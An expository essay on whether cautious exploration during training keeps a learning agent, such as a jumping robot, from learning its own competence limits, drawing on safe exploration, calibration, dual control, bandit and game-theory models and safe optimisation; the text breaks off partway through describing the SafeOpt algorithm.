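# Does cautious behaviour during training prevent an agent from learning its own limits?

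## What it means to know one's limits, and the forms caution takes

An agent that learns what it can do by trial and error will sometimes do damage when it fails. To prevent this, engineers make the agent cautious while it learns by forbidding certain actions, penalising risk, or having it ask for help. Machine learning researchers call this problem safe exploration, and psychologists study a related one in people who avoid what they fear. Caution may slow the agent's learning, and an agent that avoids difficult attempts may never find out which of them would have succeeded.

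In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) used a physics simulator to train a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on obstacles that included gaps from 0.1 to 1.0 metres wide. The trained controller's success seemed to drop at about 0.9 metres, which the researchers suggest is due to the robot's reach and its map of the ground. The map extends only about 0.9 metres ahead, so the robot can hardly tell a wide gap from the edge of a cliff, and it detects the far side too late to build up speed. If such a robot had to learn on real hardware, where a fall can break a leg, and its designers kept it away from gaps wider than half a metre, could it ever learn that its limit is near 0.9 metres?

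### Learning by trial and error

Robots like this one learn by reinforcement learning. At each moment the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase total reward. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues trained 1,024 simulated robots at once. A robot moved up to a harder level after covering more than 80% of the distance expected of it and moved down after covering less than 40%, which tends to keep practice near the limit of the robot's current ability.

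Exploration means taking actions that do not look best given what the agent knows, in order to learn from them. The simplest method occasionally picks an action at random. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems because common methods of this sort do not try to avoid dangerous actions, which outside a video game can destroy the agent or leave it stuck.

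During training, the results of actions change the policy. In deployment, the policy is usually frozen, and conditions often differ from those of training. A robot that fell ten thousand times in simulation can refuse a wide gap on a building site without losing anything it has learned. If it had refused wide gaps throughout training, it would arrive at the site with no experience of trying to cross them.

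### The competence boundary

Success at a jump is seldom all or nothing. Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, tested Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, on gaps from zero to one metre, with 50 trials at each of 101 widths. The success rate forms a curve across these widths, and the curve depends on how the controller was trained. Controllers trained on several kinds of terrain crossed gaps no better than one that could not see the ground, but a controller trained only on gaps did better.

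An agent succeeds at task *x* with probability *p(x)*, and its competence boundary separates the tasks where *p(x)* is high enough from those where it is not. *Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) tested nine-month-old infants at the edge of an adjustable gap and defined each infant's boundary as the widest gap it managed on at least two thirds of trials. The boundary averaged 26.6 centimetres when the infants leaned out from a sitting position and 10.1 centimetres when they were crawling. A 15-centimetre gap could therefore be safe for an infant while sitting but risky for the same infant while crawling on the same day.

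The probability of success, *p*, needed to justify an attempt depends on the stakes. If success gains *g* and failure loses *c*, an attempt has positive expected value when *p·g* exceeds *(1 − p)·c*, which means when *p* exceeds *c/(c + g)*. The threshold is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain.

An agent knows its limits when it has an accurate belief about *p(x)* before the attempt. A "belief" here can be any estimate that the system computes and acts on, and need not imply an inner life. Roboticists call this ability proficiency self-assessment, which *Failure-aware Policy Learning for Self-assessable Robotics Tasks* (2023) explains as predicting, estimating or measuring one's performance in a given setting before acting.

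In *VOCALoco*, Wu, Danesh and colleagues (2025) built such an estimate for ANYmal on stairs. They placed the simulated robot at random spots, ran each of its three skills (walking, climbing, descending) repeatedly from the same spot, and recorded the fraction of runs that covered 1.5 metres without the robot's body hitting anything. A neural network learned to predict that fraction from a height map of the nearby ground, and the finished system discards any skill whose predicted success falls below a threshold. The training data covered steps of increasing height and included both successes and failures. The network needed the failures to learn where each skill stops working.

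"Limit" can also refer either to an agent's present skill or to what its body could do after more practice. *Know your limits! Optimize the robot's behavior through self-awareness* (Valls Mascaró and Lee, 2024) points out that a robot may have the body for a one-legged jump but not yet have learned it. The probability *p(x)* refers to present skill, which is easier to measure than what the same body could do after more practice.

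### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates of its own success can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates, so a calibrated agent should clear three in four of the jumps it rates at 75%. Discrimination is the ability to tell the tasks one can do from those one cannot. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives this interpretation for question answering. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

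In a simple example, a robot faces ten gaps, five narrow ones that it always clears and five wide ones that it never clears. It earns one point for clearing a gap and loses one for falling. Three versions of the robot predict their chances of clearing each gap, and each version jumps only when its prediction is above 50%.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the narrow gaps | 50% for all five | 90% for all five | 80% for four, 20% for one |
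| Prediction for the wide gaps | 50% for all five | 60% for all five | 20% for four, 80% for one |
| Average prediction (true rate 50%) | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Points earned | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Robot A is calibrated, because it estimates a 50% chance of crossing each gap and can cross half of them, but its estimates don't distinguish a ditch it can cross from a ravine it can't. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same point with an imaginary language model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

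Robot B ranks the gaps perfectly but overrates itself by 25 percentage points on average. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes an extreme case, someone whose ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones even though every wrong answer is rated 99%. Robot B is easy to repair, because it earns the maximum of five points if its threshold for jumping is raised from 50% to 75%, whereas no threshold helps robot A. But somebody has to discover that the threshold should be 75%, and the evidence for that is robot B's falls at gaps it had rated at 60%.

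In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chance of success before each coding task. They measured whether the models were overconfident separately from how well the estimates ranked the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance.

Both measures depend on which tasks they include. A robot that has only ever jumped gaps under half a metre can be perfectly calibrated on those jumps and still badly misjudge its chance of clearing 0.8 metres. A fair test of whether caution harms self-knowledge has to include tasks the cautious agent would have refused.

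### Danger in the world and ability in the agent

Discussions of safe learning often conflate knowing which states of the world are dangerous with knowing what the agent itself can do. A robot could know the depth of every hole on a site without knowing how far it can jump. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, showed infants an animated character jumping over trenches of varying depth. Deepening a trench makes a failed jump worse but leaves a successful one physically identical, so in the terms used above it changes *c*. Widening the trench would change *p(x)*, because the jump would be more likely to fail.

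The best-known early test of safe exploration covered danger but not the agent's own limits. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) asked for agents that respect safety constraints while first learning as well as in normal operation. Their test takes place on a small island of square cells, where a robot that is not waterproof has to reach a goal without touching the water. At every step the program tells the robot its distance from the nearest water, so it can learn where the danger lies without getting wet. The robot also does not have to learn what it can do, because a step to the left always moves it one cell to the left unless something blocks the way.

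On the island, then, a map of the water is enough to determine which moves are safe. An agent can rely on knowledge of danger instead of self-knowledge whenever its ability is known and constant, or when no amount of skill would help. This also works for a while with the jumping robot. Engineers could mark every gap over 0.9 metres as forbidden to ANYmal, and the marks would be right until retraining, a heavy load or a worn motor changed how far the robot could jump. The review *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that babies rely on something more flexible. On its account, they avoid a drop-off because they perceive how their bodies and skills relate to the ground in front of them, not because they fear heights.

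### Forms of caution

Cautious methods differ in what they let the agent see afterwards. The simplest method is to avoid the action. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. The routine prevents a crash, but the agent gets no evidence about whether its own policy would have pulled up in time. This feedback is called one-sided because the agent sees an action's outcome only if it takes that action.

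An agent may instead act freely inside a safe set, the actions or states that it can currently show to be safe. It doesn't observe what happens outside the set, but results inside can provide some evidence about it. If success declines smoothly with width, twenty clean jumps at 0.50 metres are evidence about 0.55, and the set can grow. Some safe sets also let the agent observe its failures. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or a second controller has time to rescue it. A simulator has the same effect, to the extent that it matches the world.

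Designers can also make an agent cautious through pessimistic value estimates, which assign deliberately low values to actions that the data barely cover. These are used mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour and tries nothing itself, so whatever the record omits stays unknown. If the agent later learns from live experience, the low estimates discourage it from trying the actions that could correct them. The R-max algorithm, by contrast, gives unexplored actions high value estimates, so the agent tries them, including the dangerous ones.

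Abstention means declining to answer or act, for instance by saying "I don't know". In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered language models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. A model found out whether it could do the task only if it accepted the contract. In training, a developer who holds the answer key can avoid this limitation by having the model attempt every question first, then rewarding "I don't know" on the ones it got wrong. The model ends up just as reticent, but its training has used the outcomes of its attempts.

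The remaining form of caution is asking a mentor, who can be a trusted person or a program. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, propose a robot that checks whether it knows its current surroundings and, if it does not, asks a human how competent it is there. The robot gets information without taking the risk, but what it learns depends on what it asks. If it asks "Can I clear this gap?", it gets the mentor's opinion of its ability, whereas if it asks "What should I do here?", it gets a good action but may not learn whether its own plan would have worked. Amodei and colleagues point out that people cannot check every exploratory action, so the agent must judge which ones are risky enough to ask about. That judgement already requires some of the self-knowledge the mentor was meant to supply.

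### Two errors, and the question

Suppose the widest gap the robot can cross is 0.9 metres. If it believes its limit is 1.1 metres, it will try a one-metre gap and fall, which gives it evidence that it was overconfident, provided it survives. If it believes its limit is 0.6 metres, it will never try a 0.8-metre gap, so nothing it experiences will show that it was underconfident. A false belief that lasts because it leads the learner to avoid the evidence against it is a learning trap.

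Caution can lead an agent to overestimate its abilities as well as underestimate them. A robot confined to gaps under half a metre succeeds almost every time, and a predictor fitted to that record may well predict success at gaps of two metres. The direction of the error depends on whether the agent assumes it will fail in situations it hasn't tried or extrapolates from its past successes.

Refusals alone do not reveal either error. If a fall is nine times as bad as a successful crossing is good, a robot that correctly rates its chance of success at 80% should still not cross. Steyvers and Peters make a related point about people: what looks like over- or underconfidence can be the best policy given what they stand to gain or lose. The evidence has to come from the agent's estimates, or from having it attempt what it would normally refuse.

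One way to test this is to train two agents with the same body, learning algorithm and amount of practice, but make one of them cautious during training. Both are then tested on a range of tasks, including those the cautious agent avoided, and each agent's estimates of its success rates are compared with its own actual rates. The comparison has to use the agent's own rates because a robot that never practised wide gaps may be bad at them, in which case its low estimate is accurate and caution has only reduced its skill. The test would show whether caution makes the estimates too low for tasks the agent can do, or too high for tasks it cannot. It should also continue after the designers lift the restriction, to show whether further experience removes the error or the error keeps the agent away from that experience.

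## Models from decision theory in which caution stops learning

For a simple enough agent, probability theory can answer the question without the experiment. One example is a robot that repeatedly faces the same 0.8-metre gap. Its jumps succeed 70% of the time, but it does not know this. A crossing earns one point and a fall loses one, so the threshold for jumping is a 0.5 chance of success.

The robot starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it after each jump using Bayes' rule. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimated success rate is *(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)*. The robot jumps while this estimate is at least 0.5, which is true as long as failures do not outnumber successes. Once they do, it stops jumping, gets no more evidence and so never starts again.

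### A capable agent that gives up

The chance that this robot ever gives up, *r*, satisfies *r = 0.3 + 0.7r²*. The robot gives up at once if its first jump fails, which happens 30% of the time. If the first jump succeeds, the robot gives up only if failures later draw level with successes and then outnumber them, and each of those two steps has probability *r*. The solution is *r* = 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. (The equation's other solution, 1, applies only when failures are at least as likely as successes.) Of the robots that give up, seven in ten do so after a single failed jump, with an estimated success rate of one third.

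A robot whose true success rate is 0.3 is certain to quit, after 2.5 attempts on average. Its final estimate is never below one third, so it still slightly overestimates its success rate, but it is right to quit. This kind of caution therefore corrects an overestimate that leads to bad attempts and can preserve an underestimate forever.

A larger penalty for falling makes the problem worse. If the penalty is nine times the reward for crossing, the robot must estimate its chance of success at 0.9 before it will try. Its starting estimate is 0.5, so even a robot that would succeed 95% of the time never makes a first attempt.

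Designers can make the robot more persistent by giving it an optimistic prior. One imaginary success at the start lets it continue until failures outnumber successes by two, and four imaginary successes let it continue until the margin is five.

| Failures must outnumber successes by | Chance that a robot with a true rate of 0.7 quits | Average attempts before a robot with a true rate of 0.3 quits |
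|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 5 |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 12.5 |

A robot that quits at a margin of five has lost exactly five points. That loss seems worth accepting to cut the capable robot's risk of quitting from 43% to 1.4%, unless the first fall breaks a leg. Another remedy is to have the robot retry the gap once in every hundred opportunities after it has quit. Its estimate then approaches its true success rate however unlucky its start, and a robot with a true rate of 0.3 loses an average of 0.4 points per hundred opportunities.

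### Caution and probing in control theory

Control engineers found a related problem in which the agent keeps acting, but more and more weakly. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control, the idea that an input to a poorly understood system both moves the system and reveals how it responds. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) accordingly split the expected cost of an input into a caution term and a probing term. The caution term covers uncertainty that the input cannot reduce, although the input can change how much that uncertainty adds to the cost. The probing term covers future uncertainty, which a well-chosen input can reduce.

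Suppose a robot's leg turns an input *u* into a speed *y = bu* + noise. The gain, *b*, is how much speed the leg produces per unit of input, so learning *b* means learning something about the robot's own strength. The robot does not know *b* exactly. From here on, let *b* stand for its estimate and *p* for the variance of that estimate. If the target speed is *w* and the noise has variance *σ²*, the expected squared error is

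*(bu − w)² + pu² + σ²*.

The first part is the miss the robot would expect if its estimate were exact. The second comes from not knowing the gain, and it grows with the square of the input because a hard push through an unknown leg can go badly wrong. The input does not affect the third part. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives the cautious control

*u = bw/(b² + p)*.

When the robot is sure of the gain, *p* is zero and the formula reduces to *w/b*. A robot without caution would use *w/b* at any level of uncertainty.

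With *b* = 0.2, *p* = 1, *w* = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the cautious input is about 0.19 and the input without caution is 5. Caution is sensible here if only the next step counts, because the cautious input has an expected cost of 1.96 and the bold one has an expected cost of 26. But the cautious robot barely acts, and its expected cost is only slightly below the 2 it would incur by doing nothing.

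The agent also learns very little from the cautious input. Each step adds *u²* to the precision of the estimate, which is 1/*p*. The cautious input adds 0.037 and the bold one adds 25, or 676 times as much. After one step, the variance falls from 1 to 0.96 with the cautious input and to 0.04 with the bold one. An input of 1 would be a compromise, halving the variance in one step with a loss of 2.64.

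With a constant gain, the cautious robot may still learn, slowly. But suppose the gain drifts, as it might when a motor wears, so that the variance grows by 0.1 between steps. The first cautious step removes only 0.036, so the robot ends up less certain than it began and pushes less hard next time. If its estimate of the gain stays at 0.2, the variance is about 1.6 and the input 0.12 after ten steps, and about 4.1 and 0.05 after fifty. Waiting does not help, because a single cautious step never removes more than *b²w²*, here 0.04, however large the variance becomes. In practice each observation also shifts the estimate, and a chance shift upwards can make the robot push harder again, while a shift towards zero makes it push even less.

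This is called the turn-off phenomenon, and it is the subject of Wittenmark's (1971) report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel's (2025) lecture notes on the same problem, concludes that cautious controllers suit systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but not time-varying systems in general. The loss of information is sharper in a related economic model from Meyer and Zwiebel's (2007) *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, in which a decision-maker judges a series of opportunities. Each acceptance makes later judgements more precise, and each rejection resets the accumulated information to a baseline.

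Bar-Shalom and Tse measured the effect of missing probing by simulating a two-step problem in seven versions, with 10,000 runs for each controller. In one version the best guess of the gain was zero, so the system seemed as likely to respond in one direction as in the other. Four of the five practical controllers applied a first input of zero and had an average cost of 24.10. The best possible first input gave a cost of 17.60, and the fifth controller, Bar-Shalom and Tse's own, came close at 18.70. One of the four had no caution at all. It treated its estimate of zero as exact, which implied that inputs had no effect, so it made none. Two of the others were learning algorithms, and at least one of these was built to anticipate future observations, yet both also applied zero. An input of zero reveals nothing about the gain, so in this version the controller had to probe on purpose to learn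 it.

In the other six versions, caution mattered more than probing. In the first, for example, a controller that allowed for its uncertainty but did not plan to learn had a loss of 17.24, against 17.23 for the best possible input. Its ordinary inputs happened to be large enough to reveal the gain. However, the problem lasted only two steps, so the controller had little time to use what it learned.

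A controller that plans far enough ahead will probe even if the designer doesn't add probing. But Wittenmark's *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes the exact solution as computationally intractable, so engineers often start with a cautious controller and add probing to it. Ritschel lists several ways to do this. The designer can set a minimum size for the input, add a test signal, limit the uncertainty, or include uncertainty in the objective that the controller minimizes. All of these make the robot perform slightly worse at first so that it can learn more about itself.

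### Why patience is not a complete cure

The jumping robot also considers only its next jump. After one failure, it estimates its success rate at one third, so another attempt would lose a third of a point on average. But it also calculates a 25% chance that its true rate is above 0.5, and knowing the true rate would be worth about 0.08 points per future attempt. Over a thousand future attempts, that is up to 83 points, so a robot that took those later attempts into account would jump again.

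Economists have studied whether a patient enough agent always learns the truth by using the two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options whose payoffs the agent does not fully know, like a gambler's choice between two slot machines. In 1974 Michael Rothschild applied it to a seller choosing among a few prices without knowing what customers will pay. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) summarise the result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand. Economists call this incomplete learning.

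The reason is discounting, which means valuing a point tomorrow somewhat less than a point today. Discounting limits how much information can be worth, so after some run of failures another attempt is no longer worthwhile. If the patient robot would give up after ten failures in a row at the start, a robot with a true success rate of 0.7 would do so about six times in a million. Patience can make a trap very unlikely, but any discounting agent with a safe alternative keeps some chance of falling into one. Given its preferences, the agent is right to accept that chance, because it would lose more by eliminating it than it would gain.

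Harrison and colleagues show that learning can stop even when the agent keeps acting. In one of their examples, a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either *1.4 − 0.9p* or *0.8 − 0.3p*. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller can't learn which is true from a sale or a refusal. A seller who always chooses the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer will charge exactly 1 if they come to believe there is a two-thirds chance that the second formula is true. The seller then earns an average of 0.50 per customer indefinitely, whereas the best price would earn 0.54 under the first formula or 0.53 under the second.

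The seller in this example gets stuck because the price that looks best happens to be uninformative, not because of a fear of failure, and the loss is only 6% to 8% of revenue. Planned probing works well here. Policies that avoid prices where the two formulas nearly agree find the truth exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues also give two modified versions of the short-sighted policy. With either one, the total expected loss relative to a seller who knows the demand from the start stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

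### The hot stove effect

Learning can also make an agent look timid even if it doesn't dislike risk. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March offered this as an alternative explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. They named it the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one. Kim, Terlaak and Yu explain in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* (2023) that a risky option produces very bad results more often than a safe option with the same average. If one very bad result is enough to make the learner abandon an option, it will usually settle on the safe option and have a low opinion of the risky one.

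In the original models, a learner avoids an option completely after a bad impression. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that trying the option less often is enough to bias the learner's estimate downward. In one example, the payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An early average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after ten more samples, but an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% are below zero. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more and disappears as the number of samples grows, so a learner that keeps sampling at a reduced rate eventually corrects its estimate.

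Denrell proves that using Bayes' rule, which gives less weight to small samples, removes the bias only on average. The mean belief across all learners is correct, but most learners end with a belief below the prior mean when payoffs and prior are both normally distributed and good early results lead to more sampling.

The jumping robot follows the same pattern. In a large group of such robots, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, half should quit. In fact 69% do, and the extra 19% are capable robots that had a bad start. Yet the average final belief across the group is 0.5, which is also the average true rate. Robots that quit after one failure believe their rate is one third, and on average it is. The group is perfectly calibrated, so an audit of calibration would find nothing wrong. The error shows up only when the capable robots are examined separately. Those with a true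 rate of 0.7 end with an average estimate of about 0.55.

This reassuring average also depends on the prior being right. If designers give the robots an overly pessimistic prior, more of the capable robots quit, and the robots underestimate their abilities on average.

Information about other agents can offset the effect, because it arrives whether or not the learner acts. Kim and colleagues point out that it can also overcorrect. People tend to study successful entrepreneurs and see few of the failures, which makes risky ventures look better than they are. A robot that learned from other robots' best jumps would have the same problem.

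### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

In game theory, a self-confirming equilibrium is a stable situation in which each agent does what seems best given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's action really is the best response to what the others do.

Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, illustrate the idea with an urn of coloured balls. One third are black, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. In each round the agent bets on black or yellow and learns only whether it won. Suppose two thirds of the balls are yellow. An agent that always bets on black wins a third of the time, as it expected, and never discovers that yellow would win twice as often.

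An agent may avoid yellow because it is ambiguity averse, meaning that it prefers bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. In the standard model, the agent calculates the expected payoff under each possibility and then averages these payoffs, giving extra weight to the bad ones. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that yellow wins two thirds of the time, one third of the time or never. An ambiguity-neutral agent then values a one-euro bet on yellow at 0.33 euros, the same as a bet on black. An agent with one strong level of aversion that Battigalli and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper values the bet on yellow at only about 0.11 euros.

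*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proved a general result about this kind of caution: raising ambiguity aversion can add self-confirming equilibria but never removes any. Ambiguity aversion lowers the value of the alternatives, whose odds remain unknown, but not the value of the agent's habit, whose odds it has learned from long experience. Any habit that was stable before therefore stays stable, and others may become stable.

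In one of their examples, two players can each stop for a sure payoff of 1 or go on to a guessing game that pays one of them 4 and the other nothing. The guessing game is worth 2 to an ambiguity-neutral player who has no idea what the opponent will do, so that player never stops. To a player with enough ambiguity aversion, it is worth 1 or less. Because a player who stops learns nothing about how others play, the ambiguity-averse player can go on stopping for ever without seeing any evidence against doing so.

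The theorem assumes that agents observe their own payoffs, and it can fail if they do not. It also no longer matters when feedback does not depend on what the agent does, because the agent can then see what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and caution does not hinder its learning. If someone showed the agent in the urn example every ball, it would soon see how common yellow was, even while betting on black. Battigalli and colleagues prove that with this kind of feedback every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the players' attitude to ambiguity.

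The 2019 paper, which followed the agent over time, found that ambiguity aversion does not change the set of equilibria when only one action has unknown odds, as when a robot chooses between a risky jump and a safe detour. A neutral agent can also settle on the detour if its beliefs about the jump are pessimistic enough. But ambiguity aversion affects which equilibrium the agent reaches. The averse agent stops experimenting at least as early as a neutral one with the same initial beliefs, and it is no more likely to end up with the best action. In the urn example, patience makes a trial bet on yellow more attractive, while ambiguity aversion makes it less attractive. Even an agent willing to make one trial bet will lose it a third of the time when two thirds of the balls are yellow, and after losing it may return to black for good.

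Battigalli and colleagues argue that an agent that dislikes uncertainty would typically pay more than a neutral one for information it could buy. In their model, however, the agent can learn only by taking the action it dislikes, so it does little to reduce its uncertainty.

They also give a counterexample with three actions. An aggressive bet pays 9 on average in a good world and 1 in a bad one. A conservative bet pays 5 in the good world and 4 in the bad one, so its result reveals which world the agent is in. Not betting pays 4.2 and reveals nothing. If the two worlds seem equally likely, a short-sighted neutral agent bets aggressively. Even in the good world, it has a 10% chance of getting nothing on the first try. If that happens, it becomes pessimistic and never bets again. A moderately averse agent bets conservatively, learns in one round that it is in the good world, and bets aggressively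 from then on.

The authors think this arrangement, in which the safer action is also the more informative one, is unlikely in applications. It may be fairly common for robots, though, because designers can create it, for instance by letting a quadcopter practise high above the ground or by putting a walking robot in a harness.

### When bold action fails to correct a belief

In the models so far, agents that kept trying the risky option eventually learned how good it was. This depends on the agents knowing what their results are evidence of. In practice, a result usually reflects both the agent's ability and outside factors, and an agent that misjudges how much each contributed can act boldly for years without learning its limits.

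Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, modelled an overconfident person whose results also depend on an outside factor, which the person needs to know to choose the right action. They identified a broad class of situations in which learning about this factor leads the person away from the truth and makes their performance worse.

Suppose a robot overestimates the length of its jumps by 10 centimetres and never questions this belief. It adjusts its take-off to suit the firmness of the ground, which it initially judges correctly. When it lands 10 centimetres short of its prediction, it concludes that the ground is softer than it thought. It adjusts its take-off accordingly, but this setting is wrong for the actual ground and shortens the jump by another 1.6 centimetres. The robot attributes this loss to the ground as well and adjusts further.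 If the distance lost to a wrong setting grows with the square of the error, the robot eventually underestimates the ground's firmness by the equivalent of 12.5 centimetres of jump and lands 2.5 centimetres shorter than when it started. Its predictions then match its results, so it has no reason to reconsider.

The result depends on the robot being sure of its own ability and unable to measure the ground separately. Neither more jumps of the same sort nor more patience would help. A test on ground of known firmness would, because only the robot's ability could then explain the shortfall. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* offers some support for the prediction in people. It reports that letting overconfident participants experiment was ineffective and in some cases made their beliefs worse.

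Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases*, reach a different conclusion about overconfidence, because the people in their model can revise their view of themselves and move to a new environment. Overconfident people blame their surroundings for failures and leave too readily, but they become less confident as the same disappointment recurs in each new environment. Underconfident people may stay in a poor environment indefinitely. They act and see their results, but they don't move to the places that would show them how capable they are.

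## Theorems on finding a limit without crossing it

Most of the agents in those models could only accept or decline a single risky option. A robot facing gaps of many widths can also approach its limit in steps, using its results on easy gaps to judge which harder ones are safe. Learning theorists have worked out how fast such a search can be, what assumptions are needed to avoid every fall, and when the search has to stop before reaching the limit.

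### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a robot can jump every gap up to some limit between 0 and 1 metre and none wider, and its designers want to locate this limit to within 0.01 metres. If the robot tries random widths, its widest success and narrowest failure after *n* jumps are about 2/*n* metres apart on average, so it needs about 200 jumps. If the limit is 0.6 metres, about 80 of those jumps end in falls.

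Binary search always tries the middle of the range where the limit could still lie, so each jump halves the range. The robot needs seven jumps, trying 0.5 metres, then 0.75, then 0.625 and so on, and falls four times. Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) that, in general, reaching an accuracy of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* random trials but only about log₂(1/*ε*) chosen ones.

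Binary search is fast because it avoids jumps whose results are predictable. A pass/fail result carries one bit of information when success and failure seem equally likely, but on average only 0.29 bits when the chance of success is 95% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. The most informative jumps are therefore close to the boundary, where the robot often falls. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error* (2018) found that the advantage of choosing uncertain examples over random ones is roughly the inverse of the final error rate, or about a hundredfold when the error rate is 1%.

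Real success rates usually decline gradually, so one lucky jump could make a binary search discard the wrong half of the range. The method in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2015) makes many trials within a range before halving it. Dasgupta also shows that choosing trials well does not always help. If a robot can clear a gap only within a narrow, unknown band of run-up speeds, each failure rules out few other speeds. Finding the band then takes on the order of 1/*ε* trials, where *ε* is the band's share of all speeds.

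The robot can trade jumps for falls. The table shows how many jumps it needs, in the worst case, to place a sharp limit in one of a hundred one-centimetre intervals. (This is the egg-drop problem, a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.)

| Falls allowed | Jumps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 1 | 99 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

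With one fall allowed, the robot widens the gap a centimetre at a time until it falls. Allowing a second fall saves 85 jumps.

### When failure is forbidden

A robot that has cleared gaps of up to 0.5 metres has the same record whether its limit is 0.5 or 0.9 metres. If wider gaps are always harder, it can infer that it will clear narrower ones, but no number of successes at 0.5 metres proves that 0.51 is safe. With pass/fail results and no further assumptions, an agent that must never fail can't prove that a task is safe if it is harder than those it has already done.

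The robot can go further if it also measures its safety margin on each jump, which is the distance by which it clears the far edge. Suppose its designers know that this margin changes by at most *L* metres for each extra metre of width. Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. After a jump with a margin of *m* metres, the robot can safely widen the gap by up to *m/L* metres.

Suppose the robot's limit is 0.6 metres beyond its starting width, and its margin always equals the remaining distance to that limit. If the designers set *L* to 2, each step covers half the remaining distance, and the robot comes within 0.01 metres of its limit in 6 steps. If they set *L* to 10, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and the robot needs 39 steps. It never falls in either case. With *L* = 2 it is about as fast as binary search, because a measured margin gives it much more information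 than a pass.

The robot still learns only a lower bound on its ability from safe steps alone. After six steps it knows that it can clear every gap up to the current width, but not that it would fall at a gap 20 centimetres wider. The constant *L* limits only how quickly the margin can shrink, so the margin might stop shrinking. To rule out a wider gap without trying it, the robot would need a further assumption, such as a minimum rate at which the margin shrinks.

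Measurement errors shorten the steps an agent can take. The rule in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) subtracts the largest possible error from the measured margin before allowing any step. If measurements can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, a robot that measures a margin of 4 centimetres has to stay where it is.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this kind of stepping into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the setting *x* that maximises an unknown function *f*, while trying only settings where *f(x)* is at least a safety threshold *h*. The designers supply a few safe settings to start from.

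SafeOpt models *f* with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given the results so far, the process assigns each setting a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly a result at one setting affects the estimate at another, so *σ* is small near tested settings and larger far from them. The lower confidence bound is *ℓ = μ − √β·σ* and the upper bound is *u = μ + √β·σ*. The number *β* is large enough that, with high probability, the true values of *f* lie between the bounds at every setting in every round.

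Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the safe set. A setting *x′* belongs to it if some setting *x* in the previous safe set satisfies *ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h*, where *d* is the distance between them.
2. Find the potential maximisers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
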